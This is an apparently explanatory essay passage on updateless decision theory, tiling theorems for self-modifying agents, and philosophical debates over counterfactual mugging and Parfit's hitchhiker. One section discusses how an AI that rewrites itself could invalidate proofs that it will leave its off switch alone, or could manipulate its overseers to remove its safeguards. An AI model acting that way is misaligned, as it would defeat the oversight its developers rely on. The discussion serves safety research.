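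Another agent is certain that it will follow its rule but hasn't worked out which button the rule will select, and it assigns a 90% probability to green. It values an ordinary green press at $9, which violates Faith in Joint Argmax. A third agent knows that the rule selects green but thinks there is a 10% chance that a fault will make it press red. It also values an ordinary green press at $9, but because it lacks Knowledge of Decision Procedure. Both agents would prefer to rewrite themselves.

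Demski and colleagues give an earlier version of the theorem in an appendix and consider the main version an improvement. The earlier version requires the agent to be certain that learning one of its responses would never change which of its other responses is best. No agent can satisfy this in the button game, where it should match green with green and red with red.

### The value of an unknown move

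An agent would have to be very careless not to work out which of two buttons its rule favours, but in a harder game this uncertainty is normal. Demski and colleagues compare Faith in Joint Argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

Suppose your best move would give you a 75% chance of winning, by your own standards, but you have not found it yet. The assumption requires you to put your chances at 75% or more already, without knowing the move, on the grounds that you will play whichever move turns out best. Demski and colleagues admit that this comes close to breaking the Vingean Principle.

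An agent that knew all of mathematics could satisfy the assumption by working out the position. For any other agent, the value of a future choice may depend on calculations it hasn't done. The same sort of ignorance made logical coins difficult, but here it concerns the agent's own decision. The assumption also allows the agent to overestimate itself. An agent that wrongly expects to find a brilliant move has no reason to rewrite itself, so the theorem shows when an agent will trust its later choices but doesn't show that this trust is justified.

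The proof also requires the agent to have probabilities about its own probabilities, which can easily lead to contradictions. Paul Christiano and others developed a framework in 2013 that avoids them, but no real computer could run it. In *Seeking Collaborators*, his call for help with this research, Demski discusses a similar approach called *reflective oracles*, which let a program look ahead to the output of any program, including itself. Even if someone could build one, an agent that used it could foresee its successor's actions in detail, so its trust in the successor would not meet the Vingean requirement.

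Demski and colleagues expect they can relax the limit of one changed response per rewrite. They think some limit will remain for agents that learn from experience, because such an agent can never have seen all the consequences of a change that affects its decisions forever. If a change affects only one decision, the agent can try it and see how it turns out.

### Which way the theorems point

All these theorems start with an agent that is already updateless and show when it would stay that way, so they don't establish that an updateful agent would make itself updateless. The evidence for that still comes from comparing payoffs in particular games, such as the $4,950 that Slepnev's AI gains by writing a program that pays. Even a causal agent that does rewrite itself doesn't become fully updateless, as retro-blackmail showed.

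An agent's stability is also weak evidence that it decides well. The agent that refused to pay Omega because of Lizard World is an example. The lizards respond to its policy, not to how it came to have that policy, so Policy Fairness holds. Under UDT 1.1, the agent would keep its foolish policy and see no reason to rewrite itself.

Updateful agents can be stable too, if nobody responds to their policies. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited tiling result by Sam Eisenstat for agents that use logical inductors. His agent acts on its latest prices, and its payoff depends only on the sequence of actions it takes. Under certain assumptions, it learns to trust its own choices at least as much as any sequence of actions a fast program could dictate, though only for a fixed number of steps. The model contains no predictor like Omega, so the agent never faces a game in which it would have gained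 by binding itself.

### Treating a change of belief as an observation

A tiling theorem for agents uncertain about mathematics would need a substitute for observations. Demski and colleagues use the agent's whole state of belief, but a logical inductor assigns no probabilities to its own future price lists.

Eisenstat's extension, called *Bayesian logical induction*, supplies the missing probabilities. It starts from an ordinary logical inductor whose prices obey the basic rules of probability, so that the prices of a statement and its negation, for instance, add up to $1. It keeps these prices, slightly rounded so that only finitely many price lists are possible on any day. It then adds probabilities for statements of the form "the price list on day *n* will be *Q*", according to the following rules:

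1. If the agent supposes that a certain list will hold on a future day, it gives each statement the probability on that list.
2. If it supposes one list for an earlier day and another for a later day, it goes by the later list.
3. Today's probability for a statement is the average of tomorrow's possible prices for it, weighted by how likely each list is.

The rule about averages can be written as

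P*ₙ₋₁*(φ) = Σ P*ₙ₋₁*(day-*n* list is *Q*) × *Q*(φ)

where φ is the statement, *Q*(φ) is its price on list *Q*, and the sum runs over all the possible lists.

Suppose that "the millionth digit of pi is odd" costs 50 cents today, and that only two lists are possible tomorrow, one with the statement at 90 cents and the other at 40 cents. If *x* is the probability of the 90-cent list, then

0.9*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*) = 0.5

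so *x* is 20%. If the price does go to 90 cents, the agent can treat this as learning which list holds, just as it might learn how a coin landed. Its change of belief is then an ordinary update on an observation.

This would give an updateless agent what it needs for Omega's game. If the agent expects that by the time Omega asks, "odd" will cost either $1 or nothing, with equal probability, then the policy "pay if 'odd' costs nothing" is worth $4,950, as it would be if Omega flipped a coin.

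Unfortunately, the rules also allow an agent to be certain that its prices will never change. Today's price is then trivially the average of tomorrow's, and the agent satisfies every rule. When a price does change, the agent cannot update on the change in the usual way, because it had given it zero probability. An updateless agent with such beliefs would give no weight to ever finding the price of "odd" at zero, so it would have no reason to prefer paying to refusing when that happened.

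An ordinary logical inductor learns from experience that its prices change, but only for statements short enough to price. Eisenstat's rules don't make its beliefs about whole price lists agree with what it has learned, so Demski and colleagues regard the rules as incomplete.

The agent also has to estimate what it would earn by responding to a given list with a given action. Demski and colleagues suggest requiring its expectations to add up. If it expects $4,950 from Omega's game and $80 from a bet, it should expect $5,030 from the two together, however long the description of the situation is. They conjecture that some version of this requirement, together with Soto's rule that an agent should apply general beliefs to every instance, will let them adapt UDT 1.0 to mathematical uncertainty and prove more realistic tiling theorems. They say even those theorems are likely to be "woefully unrealistic".

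### Attempts before and after *Understanding Trust*

Soto and Demski tried to combine UDT with logical induction in 2023. They found extra conditions on an inductor's beliefs that were enough to define a version of UDT. According to Demski and colleagues, this version is not very good, and the work did not lead to a tiling theorem.

Soto and Demski drew different lessons from this work. Soto based much of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* on it, and wrote there that a really satisfactory form of updatelessness probably doesn't exist. In the funding request he drafted in late 2024, Demski acknowledged that UDT had strongly resisted attempts to combine it with logical uncertainty, but he believed he was close to a solution.

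*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) continues work on agents that rely on proofs, and suggests a way around the Löbian obstacle. An agent proves that there *will be proofs* of its successors' safety, rather than proving directly that they will be safe. It can then avoid the step that Löb's theorem blocks, from "there is a proof that this is safe" to "this is safe". Payor notes that the idea is not new and presents it as enough for basic tiling. Demski has lost interest in proof-based tiling because he thinks results based on probability can be strong enough and rely on less suspicious-looking solutions.

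Demski summarises his follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, in *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026). The first paper treated rewrites as a special class of actions that always work, whereas in the follow-up the agent can believe that any action might disrupt its calculations. For example, a robot driving over rough ground might have to consider the risk of damaging its memory. Demski calls the change an incremental improvement, and his update does not report a tiling theorem for agents that are uncertain about mathematics.

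## Why the problem was treated as fundamental, and what a wish to self-modify can show

Demski and others kept looking for such a theorem because they wanted what they proved about AI systems to stay true. Suppose a programmer proves that an AI will never interfere with its own off switch. The proof covers only the current program, so if that program has a reason to write a different successor, the proof doesn't cover the successor.

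Demski and colleagues therefore argue that an AI must start with a safe design and have no motive to remove its safeguards later, either by rewriting itself or by manipulating the people in charge of it.

### Proofs that lapse

A safeguard is unlikely to last on its own. Any argument that an AI will leave its off switch alone depends on other facts about the AI, such as how it weighs consequences, and the argument fails if the AI might change those. Suppose a proof assumes that the agent follows CDT. A CDT agent that can edit its code and expects to meet predictors will soon replace itself with an agent that doesn't follow CDT. The new agent may be just as likely to leave the switch alone, but that needs a new proof. Demski and colleagues conclude that researchers should usually ask whether a whole design would persist, including its way of making decisions. As a precaution, they would ask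 this even about an AI that supposedly cannot rewrite itself.

Updatelessness drew interest because researchers knew of few other ways to make an agent reflectively stable. In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, Garrabrant wrote that updatelessness is "basically the only way we know" to do this, and called logical updatelessness one of the central open problems in decision theory.

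The claim is most convincing for agents that deal with predictors, since an updateful agent can be stable if nobody responds to its policy. But researchers could define updatelessness only for agents that know all of mathematics from the start, and no real program does. The one known way to make an agent stable therefore did not apply to any AI that anyone could build. A program that pays Omega when the bet depends on a coin, but not when it depends on a digit, would still have a reason to rewrite itself, and doing so could invalidate its designers' proofs. Demski was already trying to solve this in *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, which proposed a logical prior meant to let an agent endorse its own mathematical improvement.

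How much this matters for safety depends on what the AI would change about itself. An AI that rewrote itself only to pay Omega when the digit is even might keep all its safeguards. Demski and colleagues admit that tiling theorems need a lot more work before they are much use as practical guidance.

They also use tiling as a test of rationality. They write that a decision theory that recommends switching to a different one is "in some sense inconsistent", and CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem. This claim is separate from the one about safeguards. An engineer may want an AI to stay as it is without believing that it decides correctly, and an agent may want to modify itself for reasons unrelated to deciding correctly.

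### Paid to be wrong

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of Omega offering to pay you millions of dollars if you believe that Paris is in Ohio. If you could edit your own beliefs, you might have good reason to give yourself this one, even though it would still be false.

A defender of CDT can treat Omega's other games the same way, as cases where Omega offers better options to people who will choose irrationally. On this view, people who take only box B in Newcomb's problem get rich because Omega gave them a better choice, but they still choose badly by leaving $1,000 behind. It may be sensible to turn yourself into such a person beforehand, just as it may be sensible to move Paris to Ohio.

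Carlsmith does not accept this defence of CDT, mainly because he thinks it is crazy to defect against an exact copy of yourself. He argues that a wish to self-modify proves little until we know more about where it comes from. He suggests looking only at changes that help across a wide range of situations, or only at fair problems.

Demski and colleagues say that a game may fairly penalise agents for walking east, because an agent can walk another way, but that penalising agents for being written in C++ instead of Python is unfair. Yudkowsky's restriction to games that respond to what an agent does or would do has the same purpose, and the tiling theorems assume this restriction.

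By this standard the Ohio game is unfair, because Omega pays for a state of mind regardless of what the agent does. If Omega instead asked where Paris was and paid for the answer "Ohio", the game would be fair, and an agent could collect the money while still knowing where Paris is. Counterfactual mugging is also fair, because Omega rewards an agent that would hand over $100, whether it would do so out of updatelessness, habit or pity.

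The reply answers Carlsmith's example, but it also weakens the argument for updatelessness. If Omega doesn't care why P pays, the AI that writes P has no reason to care either. In Slepnev's game the AI does just as well with a program that contains the line "if Omega asks, pay" and is updateful about everything else. Its wish to bind P therefore supports one particular behaviour. It supports a general theory only if the AI expects many such games and cannot write a line for each of them. A general rule then looks attractive, but it will also apply to games the AI never thought about, where its early beliefs may be worthless.

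### Writing an AI and following a theory

Slepnev had separated the question of what kind of AI to write from the harder question of what decision theory a person should follow. The payoffs that guide someone writing P do not help a person who has already computed an even digit and never had a chance to write a program. That person needs a reason to act now as an earlier self would have wished.

Carlsmith offers one using a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are stranded in a desert. A selfish driver who is very good at predicting people will take you to the city only if he expects you to pay him $10,000 once you are there. He will have no way to make you pay. If you expected to refuse, you would gladly strap a bomb to your arm, set to go off unless you paid. Carlsmith asks why you shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay.

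The standard objection is a principle the philosopher William MacAskill calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, which is that when you are certain what each option will give you, you should take the one that gives you most. In the city, refusing to pay leaves you $10,000 richer. Carlsmith finds the principle attractive but does not think it settles the matter. Everyone agrees that it is good to be someone who pays, and that you should bind yourself if you can. He suspects that much of the remaining dispute is about whether to use the word "rational" for the payment itself.

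In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, Nate Soares replies to Carlsmith on behalf of logical decision theory, the family of theories to which UDT belongs. He denies that its followers pass up guaranteed payoffs. In his view, "I am in the city and I don't pay" is not a possibility if the driver predicts accurately, because people who would refuse never reach the city, so the alternative to paying is dying in the desert.

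To explain this, he imagines someone telling you that you may have a cookie or a bonk on the head, and that you are going to choose the bonk. The cookie sounds better, but taking it would contradict what you were told, so you can't assume you would end up with a cookie. You need to know what happens to people who contradict the description, and in Parfit's case they die.

Soares adds that it doesn't help to point out that real drivers make mistakes. He has sketched, but not machine-checked, a proof that anyone who disagrees with logical decision theory must already disagree when the predictor is perfect. We can split any problem into the cases where the driver is right and where he is wrong. The leading theories combine these cases in the same way, and an agent following any of them would refuse to pay a driver who was wrong.

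Carlsmith answered that a critic might now find the theory worse, since it seems to imply false claims about what would happen if you kept your money. Soares agreed that this would be a proper objection to his position. This shifts the dispute from whether to burn money to which "what if" statements are true.

His reply does not carry over easily to the digit of pi. When the digit is even, Omega asks everyone for $100, including those who will refuse, so an agent that has computed the digit can refuse without contradicting anything it has seen. Unlike Parfit's traveller, it can't reason that it would have died in the desert if it were going to refuse. In the terms of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Parfit's case is close to all-upside, since only a traveller who will pay gets the ride. The mugging is mixed-upside, and paying makes sense only if the agent still gives weight to the possibility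 that the digit is odd, which it has disproved.

Carlsmith doubts where that weight should come from. There may never have been a time when you knew about Omega's game but did not know the digit. You would then have to judge policies from a position nobody has ever occupied, and he asks how to choose that position. For example, a soul waiting to enter the world might know some logic, or it might assign some probability to being born as a square circle.

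### Judging designs instead of advice

In a more recent essay, Demski argues that it is a mistake to think of decision theory as advice. He prefers to ask how well a decision procedure performs when someone puts it into a problem. An adviser considers the beliefs and options an agent has at a single moment and recommends the best option. On that view, UDT seems to answer a different question from CDT, about policies instead of acts, so the two need not conflict. Demski rejects this way of reconciling them.

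For this purpose he defines a decision problem as something like a program, possibly involving chance, that takes a decision procedure as input and returns a payoff and a record of what happened. The program can query the procedure any number of times about different situations but cannot read its source code, so this part of fairness is built into the definition.

Counterfactual mugging fits the definition well. The payoff depends only on a coin toss and on whether the procedure would pay if Omega asked for $100. A procedure that would pay loses $100 on tails and gains $10,000 on heads, for an average gain of $4,950 per run.

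Demski also wants the beliefs that a problem gives a procedure to match what happens when the procedure runs. He calls such a problem *calibrated*. In the Smoking Lesion puzzle, smoking is harmless, but a lesion that causes cancer also makes people smoke. Critics of evidential decision theory use the puzzle to argue that it wrongly recommends against smoking. But in a population of agents who followed causal decision theory (CDT) and knew all this, everyone would smoke, so smoking would not be evidence of the lesion. The puzzle's description would be false of these agents, so Demski would not use it to judge CDT.

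How strictly to require calibration turns out to matter. On a looser standard, Omega may ask what an agent would do on seeing tails even when the coin landed heads, and UDT comes out best. On a stricter one, an agent whom Omega consults in this way has to know that it may be inside a hypothetical. An updateful agent that hears "tails" and thinks it equally likely to be real or imagined would then value paying at

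0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

so it pays as well, provided it cares what the real agent receives. Demski leans towards the looser standard because it seems more general, though he can imagine changing his mind.

With a digit of pi, someone has to choose the probability of "odd" in the problem. If the problem uses the true digit, which is even, a procedure that pays loses $100 on every run, so the best design refuses. If the designer cannot compute the digit and gives odd and even equal probability, the best design pays. Demski allows that decision problems are imagined by somebody. Whether the design approach supports writing a P that pays therefore depends on what the designer knows.

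Demski concedes a related weakness in UDT. UDT defines a best procedure for each problem that meets his looser standard, but not one procedure that is best for all of them. The prior isn't part of the problem, so the designer must choose it. Two UDT agents with the same present beliefs can give Omega opposite answers because one designer included the millionth digit in the prior and the other left it out. CDT and evidential decision theory don't need a separate prior because they use the agent's current beliefs. Demski considers this a real drawback of UDT, and he counts the question of which mathematical truths the prior should contain among the main philosophical problems for people who favour UDT.

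The drawback is small if the agent's design includes a prior anyway. It is larger for an agent that will acquire new concepts, because its first prior cannot express some of what it later cares about. One remedy he mentions is to let the agent keep a prior alongside its current beliefs and revise both, which leads back to open-mindedness.

### A robot that Wyeth would not build

Designers can also reach the opposite conclusion. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Wyeth (2025) considers UDT as a design and writes, "I just would not build a robot that way." He calls himself a bit of an outsider to the work on UDT and wrote the post after a week of talking to people who do it.

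Wyeth objects that UDT prioritizes consistency over learning. A prior that captures nothing about reality is a set of mistaken beliefs. He expects most reasonable learners to recover from a poor prior because their evidence eventually outweighs it. An updateless agent can collect the same evidence but still choose its policy according to the prior. If the prior also covers mathematics, an early mathematical mistake can leave the agent following a stupid strategy forever.

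He also found no agreement about how far back the agent should go. The most demanding answer is to a point before its creation, in case someone studied its code when deciding whether to build it. The agent would then know only what pure reason can tell it about the universe. It seems more sensible to start shortly after the agent is switched on, when it knows some basic facts. Wyeth then asks why the agent shouldn't simply make its commitments at that moment. He answers that it can't think of them all so quickly, so UDT lets it honour them later, when it has had time to see that they would have been valuable.

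He instead favours an evidential agent, which he calls *Son of EDT*, that makes real commitments as it goes along, each based on everything it knows at the time, including mathematics. It would do well in Newcomb's problem and similar games as long as it had anticipated them, which he thinks is all one can reasonably ask.

Wyeth and Slepnev need not disagree about P. An evidential agent that has to write P before it can compute the digit will choose to pay, because paying has the usual expected value of $4,950. They differ on an agent that computes the digit on day 10, finds that it is even, and first thinks of Omega's game on day 20. A logically updateless agent with a prior from day 1 pays. Son of EDT keeps its $100 unless an earlier commitment already covers the case. It gives up the gains from games it failed to foresee, but it doesn't have to act on beliefs it held before it could do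 arithmetic.

Wyeth admits that Son of EDT might start rewriting itself as soon as it is switched on, when its beliefs are as uninformed as any updateless agent's prior. He hopes that it would need to do a lot of mathematics before deciding that a rewrite was worthwhile, and each rewrite could at least use the mathematics done so far. He also thinks that letting a brand-new agent edit itself, whatever its decision theory, is clearly unsafe unless someone can undo the changes and restart it.

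A more serious difficulty concerns the proofs that made people want stability. An evidential agent doesn't tile, so it may rewrite itself in increasingly strange ways and end up with a policy that nobody can describe neatly. Wyeth expects that researchers could still analyse its behaviour on the problems they care about, including alignment. But they would have to do this case by case, without a theorem that covers the whole series of rewrites.

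He allows that UDT might still work with a prior under which almost every commitment looks bad until the agent has become clever, but nobody has yet constructed such a prior. In comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto, who shares the intuition that a policy should be best according to one's prior, likewise suspects that updateless agents would do worse on average in complicated environments.

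### The later self as somebody else

While Wyeth objects to the prior, Anthony DiGiovanni objects to the idea that a later self owes its earlier self anything. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* builds on a thesis that Hedden defends in *Time-slice rationality*: for judging rationality, the relation between you today and you tomorrow is not importantly different from the relation between two people.

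Suppose that on Monday you want your Tuesday self to pay Omega, but on Tuesday you refuse. By Monday's odds, your two selves have together done worse than they could have. DiGiovanni sees them as two decision-makers with the same values but different evidence. Each should do what is best by its own evidence, and neither controls the result alone. If your Monday self can really bind your Tuesday self, it should. But merely intending to pay doesn't bind your Tuesday self, just as announcing your support for a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

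This gives DiGiovanni an answer to Carlsmith's question about the bomb. Suppose your mother, who values your life as much as you do, meets you and the driver in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. DiGiovanni thinks asking why your later self doesn't just pay is like asking why she doesn't just burn the money. You are already safe, and burning it wouldn't make you safer.

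DiGiovanni grants that it may be reasonable to persuade yourself beforehand that updatelessness is rational. But the benefits would come from the persuasion, so there are none if nobody was there to do it. He thinks logical updatelessness has this problem, since there was never a version of him that "floated around in a void before knowing whether they'd exist".

The objection works well against policies chosen from an imaginary starting point, such as a prior from before the agent knew that it existed or that 1 + 1 = 2. It is weaker in Slepnev's game, where the AI that writes P exists, doesn't know the digit, and can choose P's code. DiGiovanni's principles allow the AI to bind P. But he would reject the argument's final premise, that an agent that never bound itself should behave as if it had.

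According to Hedden, time-slice rationality conflicts with two widely held principles. One is *conditionalization*, the usual rule for updating yesterday's probabilities on new evidence. The other is *reflection*, the trust in one's later beliefs that Demski put into a formula. Someone who treats each moment as a separate decision-maker has to give up both as requirements of rationality. A designer could still build an AI that trusted its successors, but would do so because such an AI is useful.

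In a more recent essay that can be read as a reply, Demski treats an agent as many parts that serve a common purpose, as an animal's heart, teeth and skin do. The agent's decisions at different times are also parts of it, and good advice should not set them against each other. He speculates that an agent could still refuse Omega on this view. If the agent cares only about what happens in the actual world, its uncertainty about the coin is partly uncertainty about its own values, and its earlier and later selves may share a purpose even if they would not accept the same bet. He has not worked this out in detail.

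Demski suggested earlier that researchers may have to give up reflective stability and get what they wanted from it in some other way, which would be a more drastic retreat. The programmer with the off switch might then have to prove that every rewrite preserves the switch, even as the agent changes how it makes decisions. That proof would have to hold for successors whose reasoning the programmer cannot foresee.
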